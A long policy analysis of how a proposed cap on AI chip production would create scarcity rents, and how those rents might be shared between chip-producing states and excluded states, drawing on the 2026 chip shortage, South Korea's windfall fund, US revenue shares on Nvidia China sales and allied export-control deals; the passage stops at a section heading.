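# Paying chip-producing states or excluded states from AI chip rents

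## What a cap on AI chip production would do, and who would claim the money

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training or running large AI models. A fabrication cap is an agreed limit on how many AI chips, or how much AI computing power, the world makes in a year. It appeals to people who want governments to be able to slow or stop AI development, because a handful of factories make the chips and inspectors can count chips much more easily than software.

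A cap would also make the chips very expensive. Buyers already want more of them than the factories can supply, and a cap would hold supply down for as long as the agreement lasted. Governments could tax the gap between price and cost, and would then have to decide who gets the money. Producer states, whose firms control an essential step in making AI chips, could ask for consent payments, meaning money or another benefit in return for accepting the cap and keeping to it. Excluded states, which make no essential part of the chips and would have little or no frontier computing power under a cap, could ask for access compensation, meaning money, computing time or the use of AI models to make up for what they lose. No government has tried any of this, so the evidence on whether the tax revenue could pay both groups comes from proposals, past limits on other goods, and arithmetic.

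### From design to finished chip

American companies design most AI chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing power at over 60%. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share.

The designer sends its design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. The foundry prints the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cuts the wafer into logic dies, the parts that do the calculating. For advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at roughly 90%. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, including simpler chips, was a record 72.5%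 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts the runners-up, South Korea's Samsung and China's SMIC, at 5.9% and 5.4%. A new factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, so nobody could quickly replace Taiwan. TSMC's first plant in Arizona already makes fairly advanced chips, and the company plans five more there, which will shift some of Taiwan's leverage to the United States.

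A logic die also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks several ordinary memory dies on top of one another to supply data fast enough to keep the logic die busy. Two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make HBM. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports their rounded shares of revenue in the second quarter of 2026: 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron. TSMC then usually joins the memory to the logic die, using its own packaging method, which goes into nearly every major AI chip.

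ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that chip factories use to print the finest circuits. Japan supplies other chipmaking tools, as well as blank wafers and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern. Good figures for Japan are scarce. *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, an anonymous and undated web page, puts Japan's share at 55% for wafers and 70% for photoresists, and the share of one Japanese firm, Tokyo Electron, at 15% for equipment. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

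All five states could therefore seriously damage a cap by refusing it, though at different speeds. Factories use up wafers and photoresist every day, so if Japan refused to supply an agreed quota, or offered to supply someone outside it, the effect would matter within months. A lithography machine runs for years once installed, so Dutch leverage is mostly over factories that haven't been built yet.

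### One chip and its scarcity rent

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chip costs $15,000 to make and sells for $30,000 without a cap, leaving the producer an ordinary margin of $15,000. Under a cap, there are fewer chips than buyers want, so they bid the price up to $60,000. The additional $30,000 is scarcity rent, the extra income that exists only because the cap holds supply down. A government could tax away all of that rent and the producer would still earn as much on each chip as it did without the cap.

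The total rent to share out is the rent per chip times the number of chips sold under the cap. A tighter cap does not always increase the total, because it raises the price but leaves fewer chips to collect rent on, and above some price buyers stop buying.

Something like this has already happened without a treaty. CNAS found that by May 2026 production was "effectively capped" by how little a few cautious companies had invested in earlier years. TSMC and the big memory makers had spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and demand then outgrew supply. Computing power normally gets cheaper as hardware improves, but renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, cost more than it had several years before. Some memory prices rose by over 600% in 2025 alone. Sellers made very large profits from the shortage. *SK Hynix's record quarter* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that SK hynix had an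 operating margin of 80% in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue more than four times that of a year earlier.

This is decent evidence that short supply makes chip firms rich, but weaker evidence of what a cap would do, because much of the rise came from a surge in demand and buyers expect the shortage to ease.

It also makes the $30,000 in the example harder to estimate. Nobody can observe what chips would have sold for without a cap, and prices in late 2026 already include a shortage premium. A South Korean negotiator could argue that 80% is now the ordinary margin on memory. If the other parties accepted that, a large part of the scarcity rent would no longer be counted as rent, and SK hynix would keep it. Any agreement would have to set a baseline price, and a higher baseline would leave less money to share.

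Another problem is that, until someone taxes the rent, it goes to whichever firm in the supply chain is able and willing to raise its price. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could make, but it still reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. The rent on one finished chip might go to an American designer, a Taiwanese foundry or a South Korean memory maker, and that firm's government would have the first claim to tax it.

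### Producers, buyers and the excluded

People debating who loses from a cap tend to conflate three groups. Producers can block a cap, and large buyers pay the higher price. Excluded states buy few chips, so they pay little of the scarcity rent directly, but they lose access to what the chips can do.

Most of the buyers are in the United States. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up there and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18% for all other states. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips and data centres, based the estimate on customs records and domestic production. Ownership is about as concentrated, with five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's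 count.

Other measures give similar figures for the American share but different ones for the Chinese share. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15%, with marginal shares for Germany, Japan and France. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) counts electrical capacity at AI data centres. The United States had 67% of it in 2024 and would have 73% by 2030 if companies build what they have announced, while the ten largest national markets together would have 93%. China's share in 2030 would be only about 5%, probably because this count relies on plans that companies disclose.

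If chips kept flowing in the proportions given in Epoch AI's October estimate, about 72% of the scarcity rent would come from chips bound for the United States. This figure is rough because it treats shares of computing power as shares of spending. On this estimate, the United States would be the biggest payer into the fund as well as a producer with a claim on it, and American companies would see the tax as falling on them.

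Two other states fit the scheme badly. China is a large buyer with a small chip industry, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total stock. Japan is a producer but has very little computing power at home, so it could ask for a consent payment and also complain, with some justification, of being shut out.

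Most of the world is in a worse position. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), a paper on the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere that have little say in AI policy, notes that only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access. It also cites a forecast that training a leading model would cost $1 billion by 2027. These countries would not have bought a hundred thousand accelerators even without a cap. But a cap would deprive them of cheap rented computing, cheap models, and the chance to buy chips later, once prices had fallen.

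### The claim for consent payments

Consent payments are based on a state's power to block the agreement. If Taiwan refuses, there is no cap on advanced chips, even if the other 190 or so governments sign. A pivotal state like this can hold out for more than it would lose under the cap. The case for paying such states is that a cap the producers reject protects nobody, including excluded states, though the payments may look like rewarding the rich for being rich.

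How much they would need is less obvious. The consent price is the smallest payment that leaves a producer state no worse off under the cap than without it, and for a seller of chips it might be zero. Go back to the invented chip, and suppose a firm would sell ten without a cap and six with one. Without the cap it makes $150,000 in profit. With the cap, and no tax, it makes $45,000 on each of six chips, or $270,000. It would be glad of the cap. Only when governments tax away the scarcity rent does it fall to $90,000 and have something to complain about. So for chip sellers the need for a consent payment comes largely from the tax that would fund it, and letting them keep a slice of the rent might do as well as a cheque. (The example ignores the cost of idle factories, which would eat into both capped figures.)

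Makers of chipmaking machines are in a different position because their orders depend on how fast factories expand. A cap frozen at this year's output would not reduce this year's chip sales, but it would wipe out orders for machines to make additional AI chips. Some business would survive, because machines need parts and replacement, and the same machines make chips for phones and laptops. Still, ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose sales and, unlike chipmakers, would have no scarce chips to sell at double the price. Both groups benefit from the 2026 shortage because chipmakers are responding to high prices by building factories, which need equipment. A lasting cap would forbid that response. The Netherlands and Japan therefore have a better case than South Korea if the fund compensates producers for their losses, though Taiwan would come first if it pays according to leverage.

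Money may also be the wrong thing to offer the United States. Its president's stated objection to slowing down is that AI is a contest with China, and a share of a fund paid for mostly by American buyers would do little to address that concern.

### The claim for access compensation

Excluded states have no veto, and their claim starts from loss and fairness. They did little to create the danger, yet other governments would impose a loss on them for the sake of safety that everyone enjoys, and would collect money in the process. The loss is hard to value because it consists mostly of things that have not happened yet, but the situation of American researchers gives some idea of it. CNAS warns that the shortage could price academics out of computing power even in the United States, where companies are putting roughly $23,000 into AI for each dollar of public money in the national programme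 that gives academics access. A university in Nairobi or Dhaka would find computing power even harder to get.

There is also a practical argument. Every state has an outside option, meaning what it would get by staying out of the agreement or leaving it, and for an excluded state that could be a rival supplier. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao 2026) recounts that on the September 2026 weekend when the American companies called for a slowdown, China's president, Xi Jinping, was at the BRICS summit in New Delhi, offering developing economies a place in an open-source AI network that China would lead. Excluded states could give such a network customers, sites for data centres and diplomatic cover.

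This threat is weaker in chips than in models. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. A coalition of customers would not close that gap soon. Chinese models, however, are already widely used. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, Chinese models that anyone can download drew about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, against 33% for American developers. A cap lasting a few years could probably survive the resentment of excluded states, but one meant to last decades would give a rival chip industry time to grow, with help from sympathetic governments. The threat also depends heavily on whether China joins the cap, because if it does, excluded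 states would have no obvious rival to back.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No cap on AI chip production is in force, but a campaign to slow AI down has begun inside the industry. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

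President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and blamed "negative forces" for the warnings (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would get ahead. Chinese state media called the proposal a US containment strategy, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026). Amodei concedes that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable.

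The two governments have since made smaller agreements. In September they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Such rules determine who may have the chips but don't limit the total number worldwide.

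On 30 November the companies made another set of requests, which VandeHei and Allen (2026) list in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Amodei wants outside audits, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want shared limits on how far AI may outgrow human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. None of them asked for a cap on chip production. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Eleven weeks after the first essay, there were no new laws. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs still to settle.

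## South Korea's chip tax windfall and the US cut of Nvidia's China sales

The 2026 shortage has already produced some of the money that a fabrication cap would create, and two producer governments collect part of it. South Korea taxes its memory makers' profits as it would any company's, and the United States has negotiated a share of certain chip sales to China. Neither government needed a treaty to do this, and neither appears to have passed any of the money to an excluded state.

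A producer state receives this income without a cap on supply, so the income affects what the state would want in return for accepting one. Strictly, this income is not scarcity rent, because no agreement is holding supply down.

### Who claims South Korea's windfall

The South Korean government expects Samsung Electronics and SK hynix to pay about 125 trillion won ($82 billion at the exchange rate at the time) in corporate tax in 2027, according to Jung's *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* (2026). That is at least 100 trillion won more than they paid in 2025.

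People began to claim the money long before it was due. In May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of staff for policy, called for a national dividend, which would distribute the extra tax revenue to all citizens. The finance minister preferred a sovereign wealth fund, which would invest the money and save it for later, and the budget ministry wanted a new fund of its own. After threatening to strike, Samsung's workers had won a bonus scheme worth up to an estimated 600 million won (about $400,000) for each worker in the memory division. The labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, suggested "social solidarity wages", which would share the chipmakers' gains with workers elsewhere. Union leaders also wanted to negotiate a share for subcontractors' employees.

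*Chipmakers face pressure to share 'excess profits' despite investment pledge* (Nam, 2026) reports that Mun Geum-ju, a ruling-party lawmaker, wanted chip profits returned to farming and fishing communities because they had made sacrifices in South Korea's trade agreement with the United States. This rural claim is the closest of the Korean claims to an excluded state's, since it comes from people who say they lost out in a deal that enriched someone else.

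The chipmakers' main objection is that nobody can say what counts as "excess" profit. "How much gain is 'normal,' and at what point does it become excess?" an unnamed industry official asked in Jung's *What defines 'excess' profits and who should benefit from them* (2026). Jung Heung-jun, a labour expert, said at a government forum that July that officials were using the word for profits far above a company's own past results. They had not settled whether to measure operating or net profit. Another speaker noted that the chip industry swings between boom and bust, so any single year is a poor guide to what is normal. The labour ministry replied that it had set no criteria and wanted only to start a discussion.

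The budget ministry avoided the problem by measuring tax receipts instead of profits. According to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026), it defines "windfall revenue" as receipts that rise above their long-term trend because of a structural change or a large swing in the economy. It counts receipts above the official forecast separately, as "excess tax revenue." An international levy could similarly count only the part of a chip's price that is above a long-run trend. But treaty members would have to agree on the trend, which a ministry can set on its own.

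### What South Korea decided

On 5 July the presidential chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, announced a "future response fund" to invest the windfall (Yi, 2026, *Government eyes new fund to invest tax windfall from AI-driven chip boom*). By September the government was proposing to start the fund with 162.3 trillion won. The main opposition party wanted to use the windfall to repay government debt instead.

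The two sides reached a deal on 2 December, the day the National Assembly passed the 2027 budget. The government got its fund, but it may change only 20% of the fund's spending without parliamentary approval, not the 30% it had asked for. The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026) reports that, as a concession to the opposition, the government may also use any surplus to redeem government bonds. The budget ministry expects the fund to open in 2027 with 201.5 trillion won ($151.3 billion), including another 39.2 trillion won of excess tax revenue, which would make it nearly a quarter of the size of the national budget.

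The government had said in August that the fund would support young people, regional economies, education, large AI projects and seven industries it considers promising, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch 'future fund' with 'windfall revenue' amid chip boom* (2026). The planned uses include no national dividend and nothing for other countries.

Some South Korean officials had spoken as though other countries might share in the gains. At the International Labour Organization's conference in Geneva in June, the labour minister said that the benefits of AI should "not be concentrated only in a few countries and companies" and should create opportunities for all nations. President Lee Jae Myung said around the same time that how to use the gains was likely to become "a global agenda item". Neither man seems to have offered any money. Kim Yong-beom proposed investing some of the country's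 surplus cash overseas, which would earn a return for South Korea.

An excluded state could quote the Geneva speech in a negotiation, which might embarrass Seoul slightly. But the budget is better evidence of what South Korea would do with chip money if nobody made it share. The government planned to spend its windfall of more than $100 billion at home, even though a minister had publicly said that other nations should benefit and it had several months to decide.

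### The US share of China sales

The United States began with a much smaller sum. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with American export rules. In August it relented, on condition that Nvidia and its rival AMD give the government 15% of their revenue from the H20 and a similar AMD chip. An official confirmed the terms to the Associated Press (2025). Later that month Nvidia's finance chief said that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia made only about $60 million from H20 sales under the new licences, so a 15% share would have been about $9 million, and it is unclear whether the company paid it.

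In December 2025 President Trump extended the idea to the H200, a far more powerful chip, and raised the share to 25%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress a year later that Trump had first demanded 50%, Huang had suggested 15%, and Trump had settled on 25% (Cameron 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Nobody seems to have calculated the figure from the security risk or from Nvidia's profit on the chip.

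The government collects the money in a roundabout way, probably for legal reasons. American law bars it from charging a fee in connection with an export licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), written for members of Congress, sets out the alternative that the administration found:

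1. A factory in Taiwan makes the chip.
2. Under a January 2026 export rule, a laboratory in the United States must test the chip before it can go to China, so the chip has to enter the country first.
3. On arrival, the importer pays a 25% tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust" imports that threaten national security.
4. The chip leaves for China, if the Commerce Department has approved the sale.

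Chips bound for American data centres are exempt. The tariff therefore does not touch most of the market, which is in the United States.

The Congressional Research Service considers it debatable whether any of this is legal. A court could decide that the tariff is really an export fee, because many of the chips enter the country only for the test. The administration could answer that the tariff might also fall on some chips that stay in the United States, and that Nvidia could avoid it by making the chips there. But a court may never rule on the question, because Nvidia is the obvious plaintiff and the government could refuse the licences if Nvidia won. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in January 2026, but only to see company records.

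An international levy might be easier to defend in American courts than the China tariff if it covered all AI chips rather than only exports. The Supreme Court has allowed general taxes that fall on exporters and everyone else alike.

### What Washington has collected

The H200 tariff has probably raised little so far, though there seems to be no public total. In July 2026 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China caused part of the delay. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing requires an import licence for each case and let in a limited number of chips in August. Nvidia told investors that month that it had assumed no revenue from data centre chips in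 China in its forecast for the next quarter.

The tariff could still raise substantial revenue. Files that a House committee released on 19 November show that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s. If all of them were sold at an assumed $30,000 each, the tariff would bring in about $4.4 billion. Huang put the Chinese market that Nvidia has lost at around $100 billion a year. A quarter of that would be $25 billion a year, but collecting it would require both governments to open the trade much further than they have.

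Washington already earns more from ordinary tax. In the six months to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) recorded an income tax expense of $23.4 billion, three times as much as a year earlier. Some of that was tax on investment gains, and some was presumably owed to other countries. Even so, the American treasury, like the Korean one, benefits from scarce chips mainly through the tax it charges every company. President Trump has also said he has thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia, which would give Washington a share of the profits.

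### Selling a security control

Critics attacked both versions of the deal for putting a price on a safeguard. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argues that a 15% levy does not make an exported chip less dangerous, so the government should stop the sale if it considers the danger unacceptable. *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, calls the H200 deal a "pay-to-play scheme". After Huang's testimony, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee said the administration had put national security "up for sale". Huang called the chance to compete in China a "big gift" to Nvidia.

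The all-or-nothing argument is too strong, because governments often tax things that are harmful but not harmful enough to ban. The better criticism is that allies may find American requests to give up sales less convincing now that Washington accepts money for exceptions, as Chatham House expects. American officials spent years persuading the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to give up sales to China on security grounds. A fabrication cap would require these governments to turn down far more business. If one of them started selling exemptions, the others would have little reason to keep refusing sales.

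The deal also gives the American government a financial reason to approve more sales. Consent payments could create the same incentive if a producer state received a fixed amount per chip sold, because it would then gain from a looser cap. A lump sum that did not depend on sales, and stopped if the state broke the limit, would avoid this.

The Tax Policy Center, an American research group, expected the 15% share to encourage smuggling, sales through middlemen in other countries, and Chinese production of rival chips. A levy under a cap could avoid some of this by taxing chips at the few factories that make them, before anyone could divert them, but it would still give outsiders a reason to make their own chips.

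### How the windfall raises the consent price

A chip levy would come out of the same profits that South Korea and the United States already tax. The invented chip costs $15,000 to make and sells for $30,000 in ordinary times and $60,000 under a cap. If a shortage had already raised the price to $45,000 before the cap began, the producer would have been making an extra $15,000 per chip. With a 20% tax on profits (also an invented figure), its government would have collected $3,000 of that.

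The size of the fund depends on the baseline price. With a baseline of $30,000, the levy takes $30,000 a chip, but the producer would have made half of that without a cap. The treasury loses $3,000 and the company loses $12,000, which would otherwise have gone to shareholders, workers or new factories. With a baseline of $45,000, nobody loses anything on the chips still sold, but the levy raises only $15,000 a chip.

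Choosing the lower baseline helps the fund only if it doesn't have to pay back the whole difference. The fund keeps $27,000 a chip if it compensates only the treasury, but $15,000, the same as with the higher baseline, if it also compensates the company. South Korea's argument over the windfall suggests that its government would have trouble settling for the treasury's share. Samsung's workers were ready to strike over their bonuses, and the regions are expecting new factories.

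Starting a cap later could lower the price of South Korea's consent. Korea Pro's *South Korea's 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026) warns that the tax windfall may disappear from 2029. If the cap began after that, South Korea would lose much less and might even welcome the higher prices, whereas a cap in 2027 would reduce money the government had just promised to young people, schools and the regions.

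Some of the spending also depends on the growth that a cap would stop. *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* (Jun, 2026) reports that the September budget proposal put 21.3 trillion won into three "megaprojects" covering semiconductors, data centres and "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines that run on AI. Samsung and SK Group's chipmaking businesses have pledged a further 4,755 trillion won ($3.05 trillion) for chip plants and AI infrastructure. A fund could fairly easily replace lost tax revenue with cash. Compensating South Korea for factories that no longer had enough orders for AI memory would be harder, and would cost more with every plant the companies finished before the cap began.

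## How Washington has won the cooperation of other chip-producing states

A producer state may settle for much less than it asks for. Since 2022 the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have each given up sales or made investment promises at American request, and Washington appears to have paid them almost nothing in cash. If the same methods would work for a fabrication cap, payments for producer states' consent could be small and most of the money could go to excluded states.

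### The Dutch and Japanese deal of January 2023

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the American machines for making them. Chinese factories could still buy machines from the Netherlands and Japan. A US official conceded at the time that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us", according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

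President Biden met the Dutch and Japanese prime ministers separately in January 2023, and his national security adviser then led talks with officials from both countries. An unnamed source told Durbin and Madhani (2023, *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch*) that the three countries had reached a deal by the end of the month. The governments announced no terms, and even ASML said it didn't know the details or how they would affect its business.

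The Dutch government had barred ASML from selling extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China since 2019. In June 2023 it issued a rule that required export licences, from that September, for some deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that can still print fairly advanced chips if a factory repeats certain steps. Japan announced licence requirements for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Both governments used existing laws, and neither set of rules singled out China by name.

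ASML sold about €2.9 billion of goods and services to China in 2022, or 14% of its total sales. At 2022 sales levels, that was roughly the most it could lose in a year, and the new rules covered only part of those sales. Tokyo Electron, which sells other kinds of chipmaking machines, was more exposed because China bought roughly a quarter of its output.

Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government announced any compensation for its consent. The talks also covered aid to Ukraine "and other issues", so there may have been undisclosed favours. Both countries rely on the United States for their defence, but they also took a risk with China, whose ambassador in The Hague had warned that it "won't just swallow this".

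### The threat behind the request

Washington could also have tried to control ASML's machines without Dutch consent. The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to some goods that foreign companies make abroad using American technology or software, or equipment derived from American technology. A company that ignores the rule risks losing its American suppliers and customers. That risk is serious for ASML, because its EUV machines use a light source that it develops and builds in San Diego.

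In December 2024 the Biden administration widened the rule to cover certain chipmaking machines that contain any American chip. CSIS concludes that the definition of an American chip covers effectively every chip on earth. For example, a South Korean company's machine might contain a simple control chip that a Taiwanese factory made using one American tool. That chip counts as American, so the company needs an American licence to sell the machine to a restricted Chinese buyer. In January 2025 the administration extended the rule to the weights of trained AI models through its short-lived AI Diffusion Framework.

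The December rule exempted equipment exported from more than 30 countries. These included the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, but not South Korea. In exempting the Dutch and the Japanese, Washington held back from carrying out a threat, which is the closest thing to a payment that either received.

Threats like this lower the consent price. Suppose, with invented figures, that a limit costs a producer state $2 billion a year, and that refusing it would bring American penalties costing $3 billion. The state is better off agreeing, even without compensation. A negotiator for the fund would therefore record a consent price of zero, although the state would still lose $2 billion a year and would probably blame the United States.

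The rule is less useful for making controls work day to day. American officials can threaten a Dutch company, but they need Dutch customs officers to check its shipments. CSIS finds that the allies generally have the legal power to restrict chip equipment, so where they have lagged behind Washington, it is partly because they enforce controls weakly or are unwilling to act. Older international arrangements would not help much either. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main export control group for goods with both civilian and military uses, can take three years to add an item to its list, and every member, including Russia, must agree.

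### ASML's sales to China

ASML has not suffered the loss it might have feared. Its annual reports give its sales to China up to 2024. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, puts China's share of its sales at nearly a third for 2025, and Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, expects roughly 20% for 2026. ASML's latest forecast is for total sales of €44–45 billion in 2026, about 36% more than in 2025, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高* (2026), a Chinese report on its third-quarter results.

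| Year | ASML's total sales (€ billion) | Sales to China (€ billion) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18.6 | 2.7 | 15% |
| 2022 | 21.2 | 2.9 | 14% |
| 2023 | 27.6 | 7.3 | 26% |
| 2024 | 28.3 | 10.2 | 36% |
| 2025 | 32.7 | about 10.5 | nearly a third |
| 2026 (forecast) | 44.5 | about 9 | about 20% |

The last two rows are rougher, because they apply press reports of China's share to the company's total sales.

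In 2024, the first full year of the Dutch licensing rules, ASML sold China about three and a half times as much as in 2022. Chinese factories were buying machines that the rules still allowed, and were probably stocking up in case the rules got tighter. At Tokyo Electron, China's share of sales rose above 40%. Both companies may well have sold less than they would have without the controls, but no government had to explain a collapse in sales to its voters.

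Critics of the controls describe a much larger cost. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the United States dragged the Netherlands and Japan "unwillingly" into its contest with China. It estimates that the disruption has cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars, and names ASML, Samsung and SK hynix among the companies harmed. The essay doesn't show how it reached that total, which is hard to reconcile with ASML's sales. It is more convincing on China's retaliation, which included bans on exports of critical minerals and rare earths. This damage falls mostly on other industries, such as carmaking, and would not appear in a chip company's accounts. A producer state would have good reason to include it when working out the price of its consent.

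South Korea's memory makers also restricted sales to China and held back upgrades to their Chinese factories after direct American pressure, according to *Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano.

### Taiwan's tariff deal

The Trump administration made an explicit bargain with Taiwan in January 2026. The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs* sets out the terms. Taiwanese chip and technology companies would invest at least $250 billion in American production, with credit guarantees from Taiwan's government. In return, Washington would cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%, the same rate as for Japan, South Korea and the EU. Taiwan's opposition-controlled parliament still had to approve the deal.

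The deal also linked duty-free chip imports to American factories:

- While a Taiwanese company is building a factory in the United States, it can import 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying the chip tariff.
- Once the factory is running, the quota falls to 1.5 times what it actually makes.

Mark Li, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, calculated that TSMC could export everything from Taiwan tariff-free once 40% of its capacity was in the United States. If TSMC makes 100 wafers and 40 of them are made in the United States, its quota is 60, which covers all the wafers it makes in Taiwan. If only 10 are made in the United States, the quota is 15, and any of the other 75 Taiwanese wafers that it sells to American customers would face the tariff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Taiwanese chip companies that did not build in the United States would face a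 tariff of 100%.

It is hard to call this a payment, because Taiwan was still worse off than in 2024. Washington had imposed the 20% tariff only the year before. That tariff exempted chips, so cutting it mostly helped other Taiwanese exporters, while the chipmakers received protection from a tariff that did not yet exist.

The companies would own the factories built with the $250 billion and earn profits from them, so it would also be misleading to call the sum a fine. TSMC had already committed $165 billion to the United States, and Taiwan's deputy premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said that the headline figure reflected companies' existing expansion plans. Taiwan may lose more leverage than money. Lutnick aimed to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, and every advanced factory that opens in Arizona makes Taiwan a little less pivotal. A cap agreed in 2035 might therefore require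 a smaller consent payment to Taiwan than one agreed in 2027. But the shift may be slow. TSMC expects 30% of its most advanced capacity to be in the United States by the early 2030s, which is only about 10% of its current total capacity.

The deal would also fit badly with a fabrication cap, because it rewards Taiwan for building more. A cap that froze TSMC's American output of AI chips would also limit how many TSMC could import duty-free from Taiwan. Washington would have to rewrite the quotas, and Taiwan could reasonably ask for compensation for factories it had built under threat and could no longer fully use.

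### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the US State Department set up Pax Silica, or "silicon peace", a group meant to make supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals less dependent on China. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed first. Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* lists Greece, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway as later members.

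The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign until 23 June 2026, the same day as the European Commission. Germany joined that week too. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official behind the group, said Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would follow within days, bringing the membership to 24. Taiwan, the state with the most power to block a cap, has taken part in summit sessions but had not signed by then.

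Members accept no legal obligations. Elcano reads the declaration as a political message that divides the world into allies, who help run the supply chain, and clients, who may buy from it on American terms. In a shortage, allies would get priority.

Priority access to chips could win producing states' consent at no cost to the fund. Under a fabrication cap there would always be a shortage, so a guaranteed place in the queue would be worth a lot, especially to Japan and the Netherlands, which have little computing power at home. But Pax Silica doesn't guarantee one, and France, among its loudest critics in Europe, has called it an attempt to "colonize Europe".

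The Dutch had a more immediate reason to sign. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, had gone to Washington mainly to argue against a bill in Congress. The cabinet hoped looking like a reliable partner would help persuade Congress that the existing Dutch restrictions were enough.

### The MATCH Act

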